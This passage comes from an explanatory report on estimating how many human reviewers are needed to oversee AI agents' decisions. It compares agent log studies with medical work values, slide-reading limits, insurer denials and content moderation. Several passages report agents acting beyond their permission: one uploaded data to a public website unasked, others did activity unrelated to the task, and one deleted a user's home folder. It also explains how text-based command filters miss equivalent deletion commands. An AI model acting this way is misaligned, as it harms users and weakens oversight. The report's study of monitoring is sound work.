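Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use the same word for different units. In AgentLogs, a session is one run of the agent in response to one request. Two other studies use the word for a whole conversation, which may contain many requests. One is Microsoft's study of Copilot inside programmers' editing software, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, which covers 774.7 million tool calls from a single week in June 2026. The other comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, who gathered 2 million tool calls from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. Lining up the units gives very different averages from those that a reader would get by matching the labels:

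| Dataset | Tool calls per request | Tool calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | 45.6 | 78 |
| Microsoft's Copilot study | 7.6 | 43.6 |
| SWE-chat | about 9 | about 110 |

The agents on GitHub make six times as many calls per request as those in the editor. Comparing "sessions" hides this difference, because the two kinds have similar counts, at 45.6 and 43.6 calls. The agents on GitHub work alone until they have something to submit, whereas a programmer at an editor tends to ask for smaller things and look at each result. A company that moved its programmers from the editor to agents on GitHub could see its call count rise sharply without any change in the number of decisions that need review. Anthropic changed units in a later study, which covers about 400,000 interactive coding sessions, so its results can't be compared with the 0.8% of calls.

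Averages also hide how uneven the work is. In Microsoft's data the median conversation had 13 tool calls and the mean was 43.6, because a tenth of conversations had more than 111. A planner who multiplied the number of conversations by the median would miss more than two-thirds of the calls. (Dividing Microsoft's total number of calls by its total number of conversations gives 57, so the published mean probably rests on a slightly different set.)

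Some of the extra calls are only retries. Liu and colleagues found that in 9% of requests the agent got stuck on failures, such as a program that wouldn't build. These requests typically took 34 rounds of tool use, compared with seven for requests that mostly involved reading code. Failed builds leave a reviewer nothing to approve, but repeated attempts to send a payment might need review if some went through despite an error message. A log therefore has to record whether each call succeeded as well as what the agent tried.

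Counting users' requests would not show how much work agents do. In the Copilot data, the agent started 87% of the calls to the language model without new input from the user. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar outside programming. A research agent in Microsoft 365 called its model 9.4 times per request, compared with 2.5 times for the ordinary chat assistant. These figures count calls to models, not tools, so they don't give a number of actions. But they show that an office that replaced its chat assistant with an agent could have nearly four times as many model calls for the same number of requests.

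### Commands that don't show what they do

In AgentLogs, 37.4% of the tool calls, more than 10 million, are shell commands of unknown importance. Reviewing them all would take about 530,000 hours at 3 minutes each, and ignoring them would leave out every deletion or upload that an agent made through the shell.

The share of calls that are shell commands depends on what other tools the agent has. Shell commands make up more than 45% of calls in SWE-chat, mostly for handling files and recording versions of code. In Microsoft's Copilot data they make up only 17%, probably because that agent has separate tools for reading files, searching and building programs. Narrow tools make decisions easier to count in both logs and specifications. But Microsoft's log recorded only the names of the tools, not what the agent typed, so the 17% can't be sorted any further.

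Recording the full text of each command doesn't always show a reviewer what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and found 31 in which the request for approval didn't show the user what the command would do. A user who sees `python3 setup.py` can tell that the agent is asking to run a script called setup.py, but not what the script does, and approving the command approves everything in the script.

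Many different commands can also have the same effect. A filter that looks for `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, will miss `unlink`, `find -delete` and a line of Python that does the same thing. A command can also do something different from what its author intended. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because an unquoted tilde is the shell's abbreviation for that folder. Filters that classified commands by their text were a factor in 52 of the 290 reports. People write such reports when something has gone wrong or they have found a weakness, so these numbers don't measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

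The agent's log can be incomplete as well as unclear. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that if an agent runs a script that reads the user's passwords and sends them to another computer, the log shows only the command that ran the script. They instead record every file that a program opens, every other program it starts and every computer it contacts. They ran agents three times on each of 77 test tasks and found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of the tasks that the agents completed successfully all three times. A check of the final result would have missed this activity.

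Records at that level help a planner decide which commands to count, but they are a poor unit for staffing because one command can open hundreds of files. Software can search the records for effects the planner has listed, such as reading a password file or contacting an unfamiliar computer, and identify the commands responsible. Bühler and colleagues' general rules caught four of the five kinds of attack they tried and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. That is encouraging, but 50 runs are too few to predict a false-alarm rate over millions of calls.

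Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, shifts review from an agent's individual commands to their combined effect on files. It holds all the changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and shows in one list what the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. In 11 test tasks with hidden damaging side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

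For staffing, this replaces the review of hundreds of commands with one review of the net changes. It can't cover effects that happen immediately. An agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS requires permission before the agent can access sensitive files, and a file system can't hold back a payment. But most organisations already have records of the effects they care about most. The payment company's statement lists every refund that went out, whichever tool or command the agent used, and the mail server lists every message. These records are better than the agent's own log for counting payments and emails, though they leave out decisions to do nothing, such as refusing a refund.

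### Rating an agent by its tools

An organisation that has no log yet can start from the list of tools that its agent will have.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Experts who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

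Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general tools that can operate a web browser or a whole computer. This makes it harder to judge an agent by its tools, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or empty a bank account.

Stein also rated the stakes of each action tool using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to a work task in the database, and through it to an occupation. O*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100, based on a survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein calls a tool low-stakes if its occupation scores below 50 (a tool for testing software, for example), medium-stakes from 50 to 75 (building websites), and high-stakes above 75 (making financial trades). Most action tools belong to medium-stakes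 occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more tools than one would expect given its high stakes. The number of MCP servers (bundles of tools) that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

A manager could apply the same procedure to a planned agent in an afternoon, without a log. For the refund agent, this would exclude the lookups and leave the payment, the message and perhaps the entry in the shop's records as a reasonable first list of things to review.

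Another way to judge an agent in advance is to read the code that runs it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for making agents. They gave each application a lower, middle or higher level of autonomy on five points:

- **Actions:** whether the agent can only talk, can use a fixed set of tools, or can run any code.
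- **Environment:** how well the agent is shut off from the internet and from the computer it runs on.
- **Orchestration:** whether the order of its steps is fixed, flexible within limits, or open-ended.
- **Human involvement:** whether it always consults a person, does so only about when to stop, or never does.
- **Observability:** whether users get a clear display of what it is doing, only logs, or nothing.

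AutoGen has a setting that directly affects staffing because it controls when an agent asks for a person's input. Its values are "always", "terminate" and "never". If an agent takes 50 steps on each of 20 tasks a day, "always" produces 1,000 requests a day and "never" produces none. The setting can be found in the code, but the number of steps per task has to come from a log.

The rating for actions is less useful. Eight of the ten applications got the highest level because they could run code, which puts an agent that tidies spreadsheets in the same class as one that manages a company's servers. The three raters also agreed least on this rating.

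### Comparing the inventory with the log

Ratings made in advance can be checked against what agents do once they are running, and they fail in two ways.

Agents hardly ever use many of their tools. Microsoft's Copilot agent had more than 40 tools, but 11 of them accounted for over 90% of the calls, and a single tool for reading files accounted for 35%. A planner who assumed that calls were spread evenly over 45 tools would expect about 2% for each and would underestimate the file-reading tool's share by a factor of sixteen. Planners can't ignore the rarely used tools, because these may still include the most dangerous ones. An inventory can show which rare calls to watch for, but not how often they will happen.

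Stein's usage figures have the same weakness, because they count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers one tool for sending payments and nine for looking up balances, a download adds one to each of the ten, even if the agent only ever looks up balances. Stein notes that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The 65% is therefore evidence of what people install, but weak evidence of how much agents do with it. Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible is consistent with the 65%, since editing a file counts as an action and is usually easy to reverse.

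The other failure is that a tool inherits the importance score of a whole occupation, whichever task it performs. A financial manager's decisions can ruin a company, so a tool that formats the manager's spreadsheets gets the same high score. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less important tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images rather than authorise prescriptions. The score can also be too low. A data-entry clerk may have little influence at work, but an agent with the clerk's access could delete every customer record.

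Like a COSMIC score, the rating ignores how much money a payment tool sends. Stein describes the absolute values as "meaningless and imprecise" and leaves them off the chart of occupations, so there is little reason to rely on the cut-offs at 50 and 75. The ratings are probably most useful for deciding which tools to look at first. They can't serve as consequence weights for individual decisions, because those weights depend on the amount, the recipient and the chance of reversing the action, which are known only when the agent calls the tool.

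The list also needs to include tools that only read data. Stein's three categories sort tools by what they change, so a tool that displays medical records counts as perception. In Anthropic's sample, displaying medical records ranked among the riskiest activities, because showing a record to the wrong person does harm even though it changes nothing.

### Harmless calls that add up

All these methods score one call or one tool at a time. Some consequential decisions arise only from a combination of calls, so a count of single calls will miss them even if every label is accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see how actions in its sample combine into longer sequences, because it could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same piece of work.

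Orders that are each within a spending limit can add up to a large sum. Suppose an agent may spend up to €500 without approval and places 40 orders of €450 with one supplier in a week. A rule that checks each call separately flags none of them, although the agent has committed the company to €18,000.

Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. Reading a confidential file is normal for an agent that has to summarise it, and so is uploading a file to a website, but doing one after the other may leak confidential information. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own computer and uploaded it to a public website without permission so that it would have a web address to cite.

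Combinations are hardest to see when they are spread over many separate pieces of work. If the refund agent refuses 200 customers who report the same fault in the same model of kettle, each refusal concerns €40 and happens in its own conversation. Together, the refusals amount to an €8,000 decision by the shop not to accept claims about that fault. No manager made that decision, and a reviewer who read only one conversation might find the refusal reasonable.

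An organisation can count the first and third kinds by adding up values over a group of calls. For a group g, such as all payments to one supplier or all refusals about one product, it sums the value v of every call within a period and flags the group when the total reaches a limit L:

Σ vⱼ ≥ L, for all calls j in group g within the period

With L at €5,000 a week, the 40 orders become one item for review, and so do the 200 refusals if they fall in the same week. Combinations of different actions need a rule about order instead, such as "any upload that follows a read of a confidential file in the same session". The decision volume is then the number of calls that are consequential by themselves plus the number of groups and sequences that the rules pick out, counting any duplicates only once.

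These rules will also flag much ordinary business. A restaurant's weekly orders from its regular butcher would exceed the limit every time, so somebody has to read the first few weeks of flagged groups and adjust the limits. The rules can also flag only combinations that someone has thought of.

They also depend on what the log contains. Each entry needs to include a task identifier, the customer or supplier, the amount, what the agent typed and whether the call succeeded. Microsoft left the typed text out of its data for confidentiality, and Anthropic couldn't link its customers' calls into sessions. A company that runs its own agents can usually record both the text and the session, so it is better placed to count their decisions than researchers studying other people's agents.

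Fewer items will reach reviewers this way, but each will take longer. A reviewer can check one €450 order against a price list in a minute or two. To judge the 40 orders together, the reviewer has to find out what the company needed, whether another supplier was cheaper and why the agent kept ordering from the same one. This would take far longer than the 3 minutes per item assumed so far.

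## Clinicians: work values, reading limits and rapid sign-off

Reviews, like doctors' work, can take a minute or an hour. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people 65 and older and some younger disabled people, pays doctors for thousands of different services, so it needs one scale that covers both a skin check and a heart operation.

### Rating work against a reference

Medicare used to base its payments on what doctors charged. Hsiao, Braun and colleagues (1988), in *National Study of Resource-Based Relative Value Scales for Physician Services*, worked out an alternative based on the resources each service uses. They surveyed physicians in 18 specialties about the work involved in 409 services.

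NY Doctor (1988) printed some of the questions for dermatologists. One was how long it takes to cut a small changing lesion from a man's back, not counting the time before and after. Another had doctors rate the technical skill and physical effort of other services against a follow-up visit for psoriasis, which was set at 100. A rating of 250 meant two and a half times as much skill and effort, a ratio that function-point ratings of low, average and high can't express.

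The team's paper *Estimating Physicians' Work for a Resource-Based Relative-Value Scale* divides a physician's work into time, mental effort and judgement, technical skill and physical effort, and psychological stress. Physicians could also rate the total work of a service directly, and their ratings were so consistent that the team thought them probably valid. Consistency doesn't fully support that conclusion, because doctors in one specialty could all share the same wrong impression of how long something takes. The team linked the specialties' separate scales using pairs of services from different specialties that physicians judged to need about the same work.

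*Measuring the dimensions of physician work* tested the idea by having 44 internists rate 11 services. The dimensions explained 85% of the variation in total work scores, and time mattered most. But the same doctors supplied both sets of ratings, so the result doesn't show whether either set would match measured times.

The modern payment formula adds two other components to the work value:

payment = (work + practice expenses + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor

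Medicare then adjusts for local costs. The conversion factor for most clinicians in 2026 is $33.4009, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Takeaways* (2025). Three ordinary office visits with an existing patient have these work values:

| Minimum length of visit | Work value | Payment for the work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | $23.38 |
| 20 minutes | 1.30 | $43.42 |
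| 30 minutes | 1.92 | $64.13 |

The work value for these visits rises almost in proportion to the minutes they take, although a doctor can also choose the billing code by the complexity of the decisions. The work value therefore weights visits by effort. Medicare's separate malpractice component, which reflects what doctors pay to insure themselves against claims, comes closest to weighting by consequences.

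An organisation could use Hsiao's method to estimate the length of reviews that nobody has timed yet. Suppose its reviewers rate the work in a refund check at 100, a change to a supplier's bank details at 250 and a group of 40 related orders at 1,500. If the refund check takes 3 minutes, the other two should take about 7.5 and 45. A day with 60 refunds, 8 bank changes and 2 groups of orders then needs 330 minutes of review, slightly more than one reviewer can do in 5 productive hours.

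The conversion to minutes is only a starting estimate. If reviewers rate the bank change at 250 partly because they dread getting it wrong, reviewing it may take less than 7.5 minutes, though they may still need the leftover time to recover.

### When the surveyed times are too long

A committee convened by the American Medical Association (AMA) now surveys doctors and recommends work values. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, makes the final decision.

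CMS has come to distrust the surveys. According to TechTarget, CMS complains that the data are subjective, that few doctors respond, and that the committee re-examines only a small part of the list each year, which leaves some values too high. A procedure may become much quicker once surgeons have done it hundreds of times, but its value stays the same until someone reviews it. In a statement quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026*, CMS says that Medicare's advisers, government auditors and researchers have all found certain procedures overvalued and time-intensive services such as primary care undervalued.

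The doctors who answer the surveys also have a financial interest in the answers. Reviewers of agent decisions would have a similar but weaker interest, because longer time estimates would get them more colleagues, though their manager may prefer shorter ones.

For 2026 CMS introduced an "efficiency adjustment" that cut both the work value and the time allowed for performing most services by 2.5%. McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat”* explains that CMS got this figure by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, a measure of what it costs to run a practice. CAPC, a palliative care organisation, notes that services doctors bill by time, including office visits, are exempt.

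This correction is crude because it takes a 40-minute procedure down to 39 minutes whether surgeons now need 25 minutes or still need 40. If they need 30, CMS would have to repeat the cut about eleven times to reach that figure. The American Medical Association's *What to expect from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* warns that this and another cut could lower the quality of care and worsen health outcomes.

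Besides timing its reviews, an organisation can ask reviewers how demanding the work was while they still remember it. The University of Cincinnati's *Physicians in Varying Specialties Endure Similar Levels of Mental Effort, Stress* (2011) describes a study that asked doctors this using standard workload questionnaires. Mental effort and stress were similar across specialties, but family physicians reported significantly more time pressure than general internists or surgeons.

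### A hard limit on slides

Work values add up without limit, so a doctor who does twice as many procedures earns twice the units, even if the last few are careless. US regulations do set a maximum for one kind of medical reading.

A cervical smear is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A trained reader, called a cytotechnologist, searches it under a microscope for the few cells that might be cancerous or precancerous. Most slides have none, so the job is mainly one of staying alert. Under the federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, at however many laboratories they work. The full 100 must take at least eight hours, and the rule scales the maximum down for anyone who spends less time reading:

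maximum slides = hours spent reading × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who reads for three hours between other duties can examine 37 slides. The formula works out to at least 4.8 minutes per slide on average.

Each reader also has a personal limit, which can be much lower. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets it from the reader's measured performance and reassesses it at least every six months. Performance is measured partly by rechecking a tenth of the cases that the reader called negative. Under the rule, the general limit of 100 "must not be employed as an individual's performance target" (quoted in Roberson, 2012, a presentation to a federal advisory committee). Laboratories must also record the hours each person spends reading.

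Personal limits affect how many readers a laboratory must hire. A laboratory that receives 1,000 slides a day needs ten readers if all of them can work at the legal maximum, and 15 if their personal limits average 70. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) separately requires a laboratory to have "a sufficient number" of qualified cytotechnologists. Like the EU's AI Act, this requirement doesn't specify a number, but an inspector can check a laboratory's staffing against the slide limit.

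### Counting slides that a machine has already searched

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that scans a slide and picks out the areas a reader should look at. If the reader sees nothing suspicious in those areas, the review ends. Otherwise the reader examines the whole slide.

The FDA set the limit for that device at 200 slides a day, and a competitor got 170 five years later, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Laboratories were unsure how to count a day of mixed work, so CMS clarified the rule in 2010:

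| What the reader examines | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine picked | 0.5 slide |
| The whole slide, without the machine's areas | 1 slide |
| The machine's areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

The total still can't exceed 100. A reader who views only the areas the machine selected on 120 slides, and views those areas and then the whole slide on 25 others, has used 60 + 37.5 = 97.5 of the allowance on 145 slides.

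If every slide goes through the machine and the reader has to examine a share f of them in full, the daily maximum is

N = 100 ÷ (0.5 + f)

When f is 0, a reader can review 200 slides, which matches the first device's limit. The maximum falls to 142 when f is 20%. At 50% it is back to 100, so the machine no longer saves reading, and above 50% it adds work.

The same calculation applies to an agent whose log comes with an automatic summary. Suppose a reviewer takes 2 minutes to read a summary and, when it looks doubtful, 4 more to read the full record. Compared with reading every record in full, the summaries save time only if reviewers open fewer than half of the records. Someone should measure that share before reducing the staff.

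### Whether 100 is too many

Roberson's presentation points out that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening and much other laboratory technology, and asks for flexibility to accommodate new technology. This argument could justify a higher limit for machine-assisted work, but the evidence on accuracy favours a lower one. In a study published in 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues raised the load of readers using the first device above 100 slides a day, and the readers became significantly less accurate. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later advised laboratories to keep their average at or below 70 slides a day.

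New York is stricter than the federal government. Its proposed standards, published by the state's public health laboratory (Wadsworth Center, 2026), allow 80 cervical slides in a workday of at least eight hours, or 6 minutes each.

None of these numbers would suit a refund desk. Slides are much alike, the reader checks each one for the same thing, and the answer is nearly always on the slide itself, whereas a refund reviewer may have to phone a courier. The procedure is more useful for agent review. A supervisor re-checks some of each person's approvals and lowers that person's limit if too many mistakes got through.

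### Two readers only for the riskiest scans

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers tested whether software could select which scans needed a second reader.

A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University, so the radiologists had help with reading as well as fewer scans to read.

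Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Double reading of 10,000 scans takes 20,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 11,200, enough to read each scan once and about 12% of them a second time. The radiologists found 2.3 times as many cancers per reading (1.29 ÷ 0.56).

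Some tumours that screening detects would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The number of interval cancers is a better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening had not detected and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026).

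ecancer describes this as AI reducing later diagnoses by 12%, which overstates the result. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cancers and 93, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. The trial's design was to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse, and on that question the answer is fairly convincing.

According to epocrates, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. The difference in cancers caught has the weakness already mentioned, since finding harmless tumours would also raise the share. The equal all-clear rate matters for staffing because follow-up examinations for extra false alarms would have used up some of the saved time.

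The 44% also measures readings rather than minutes. A radiologist may take longer over a scan when they know that nobody else will look at it, or when they have to consider the software's marks.

MASAI does not support reviewing only the riskiest few per cent of an agent's decisions, because every scan in the trial had at least one human reader. For 10,000 payments a day at 4 minutes per review, the trial's rule would cut the staff from 267 reviewers to 149, still far more than most companies would hire. The evidence suits an organisation that already has two people approve each payment and wants to know whether one would be enough for most of them.

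Such an organisation would also need its own version of the interval-cancer count. A refund desk will hear from many customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused, but hardly ever from customers it wrongly paid. The desk would have to re-check a sample of approved refunds to find those errors.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors can also sign off on decisions without reviewing them. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

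The system is called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the code for a test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

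The reason was partly the cost of staff. Former executives said a conventional denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheaper claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. At a few hundred dollars per review, those denials would have lost money. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, said reviewing each claim by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

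Cigna says in a published defence that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also says that 94% of the claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, that denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that the system uses no AI. A doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

If the 94% held for the two months in question, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, and the software passed only 6% of the claims to a person. Even that modest escalation rate produced far more work than the doctors could do carefully. The denials took 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would have taken 20,000 hours at 4 minutes each. With 40 working days in the two months and 5 productive hours a day, Cigna would have needed 100 doctors doing nothing else.

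The four-minute comparison has a basis in Cigna's own dashboards from early 2022, which allowed that long for a prior authorisation, a decision on whether to cover an expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some medical directors complained that they couldn't do those cases properly in four minutes. Checking a mismatched code is simpler and should take less time, but hardly two hundred times less.

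Few patients object, so complaints are a poor check on this kind of review. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. Cigna rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found it justified.

### The case in court

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. The judge threw out the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six patients also lost their other claims, because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they had no evidence that it had.

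For the others, the judge looked at the insurance plans' promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise when using PxDx because doctors signed the denials. The judge disagreed, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. California law also requires a qualified professional to make such denials, and the judge wrote that the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds per request.

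The word "allegedly" matters because at that stage a court assumes that most of what the plaintiffs say is true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

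By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and lawyers were questioning its witnesses. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027.

### Dividing time by signatures

The calculation behind the 1.2 seconds is one that any organisation can do with its own approval records:

seconds per decision = reviewer's time in seconds ÷ decisions signed

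It works even without a record of how long each review took, because working hours set an upper limit. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to the spreadsheet that ProPublica saw. Forty working days of eight hours come to 1,152,000 seconds. If that doctor had done nothing else, with no breaks or meetings, each claim could have had at most 9.5 seconds. This figure doesn't depend on the disputed 1.2 seconds, only on the tally of denials. (Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the tallies.)

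An auditor then needs to know the minimum time a real check takes. Suppose a refund reviewer signs 900 decisions in 5 hours, or one every 20 seconds, and even a quick reader needs 45 seconds to read the customer's message, the order and the courier's record. A quick reader could finish only 400 in that time, so the reviewer signed at least 500 of the decisions without fully reading the material.

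The auditor should do this separately for each reviewer and each type of decision. A team average of 60 seconds could combine one person who takes two minutes with another who approves everything on sight. Batches need particular care, because a reviewer may spend ten minutes investigating one supplier and then approve 40 similar orders with one click. That averages 15 seconds per order, which may be reasonable.

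A very short review time is good evidence that nobody read the material, whether the cause is too few staff, the fatigue that leads clinicians to dismiss frequent computer alerts, or a manager who rewards speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. If an organisation gives reviewers a target for seconds per decision, longer times will not be good evidence of reading either, since anyone can leave a refund open for 45 seconds without looking at it.

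## Content moderators: staffing for millions of decisions

Cigna's software sorted claims before its doctors signed them, and social media companies do something similar on a much larger scale. They employ thousands of content moderators to decide which posts stay online, and software settles most cases before a moderator sees them. European law now requires the largest platforms to publish figures on their moderators, decisions and errors, so outsiders can try the staffing calculation on real numbers.

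### How a post reaches a moderator

In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) describes how Facebook reviews posts. After a user reports a post or software flags it, a moderator checks it against the platform's rules and removes it or leaves it up. An appeal may follow.

Software sorts much of the material before a moderator sees it, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Matching software looks for near-identical copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes them. AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. The models then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a moderator. Meta ranks the posts awaiting human review by severity, likelihood of a violation and how fast they are spreading.

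A fast-spreading post about suicide therefore goes ahead of an insult reported hours earlier. The speed of spread is a consequence weight that changes by the hour, and using it puts first the posts whose harm a moderator can still limit. A refund desk could order its queue similarly, reviewing payments that leave the bank this evening before refusals that can wait until tomorrow.

Several users can report the same post, so reports can outnumber the items that need review. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech about only 30,128 pieces of content, according to Social Media Today. If software merges the duplicates, a planner who budgeted one review per report would hire almost twice as many people as the work requires. Counting alerts about AI agents can lead to the same overstaffing when several monitors flag one payment.

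### Two hundred items a day

In 2020, users and software flagged more than 3 million items a day on Facebook, according to Barrett, and 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. That comes to 200 items per person per day. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted in 2018 that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. At an error rate of one in ten, 3 million reviews would produce 300,000 mistakes a day.

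The figure of 200 items per moderator per day is rough. If each moderator worked five days a week, only about 10,700 were on shift on an average day, and each had 280 items. With 5 productive hours, that leaves 64 seconds per item instead of 90. The 3 million items also exclude Instagram, which the same people moderated. On the other hand, software may have handled some of the flagged items without human review.

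Barrett recommends doubling the number of moderators so that they have more time for difficult decisions. Extra time would reduce mistakes caused by haste, such as misreading a sarcastic post, but would do little to prevent those caused by not knowing the local slang. Barrett also found that moderators spent time and attention on disputes with the quality-control staff who checked their work. Those disputes reduce productive hours too, so a planner who adds a second layer of checking should allow for them.

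### Why spam needs so few people

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report how much content they take down and how often their automated systems are wrong, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language.

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software made 81% of these removals, but its share varied greatly by subject. The last column subtracts the automated removals from the total:

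| Subject | Removals | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99.4% | 62,102 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 93.6% | 185,021 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49.1% | 470,305 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 14.7% | 1,156,494 |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11.1% | 606,854 |
| All subjects, including others | 23,800,120 | 81.3% | 4,460,439 |

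Spam made up 46% of all removals but only 1.4% of those left to human moderators. Bullying and violence together made up under 9% of all removals but 40% of those left to moderators. A moderator often has to know who is talking to whom to judge whether a remark is bullying, while one judgement is enough for a thousand copies of the same fake advertisement.

Meta doesn't publish handling times, but if every removal took 3 minutes, the bullying cases would need about 93 moderators, each working 5 productive hours a day for 125 days in the half-year. The spam cases would need five, although Facebook removed eight times as much spam. An organisation whose agent does several jobs should expect a similar pattern and work out the escalation rate for each type of decision before adding up the hours.

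Even the 93 is too low, because it covers only posts that came down, and people also read posts that they leave up. Meta's report gives a rough idea of how many. Under the DSA, anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and people at Meta review every notice except duplicates, which get the same decision as the original. Facebook received 653,888 notices in the half-year and took content down or blocked it in response to 126,561, or about one in five. If moderators also had to read five posts for each bullying removal, the bullying queue would need about 460 people.

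### Small languages

A Polish moderator with nothing to do can't clear a backlog in Latvian. Each language therefore needs its own staffing calculation, except for material such as nudity, which people can judge without reading anything. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for that kind of material. For the rest, platforms report moderators by language. The TikTok and YouTube columns come from INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a comparison by a network of groups that monitor online hate:

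| Language | Meta, first half of 2025 | TikTok, late 2024 | YouTube, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 310 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 531 | 543 |
| German | 635 | 532 | 250 |
| Italian | 343 | 290 | 175 |
| Polish | 135 | 146 | 230 |
| Romanian | 84 | 99 | 56 |
| Latvian | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Estonian | 3 | 17 | 10 |

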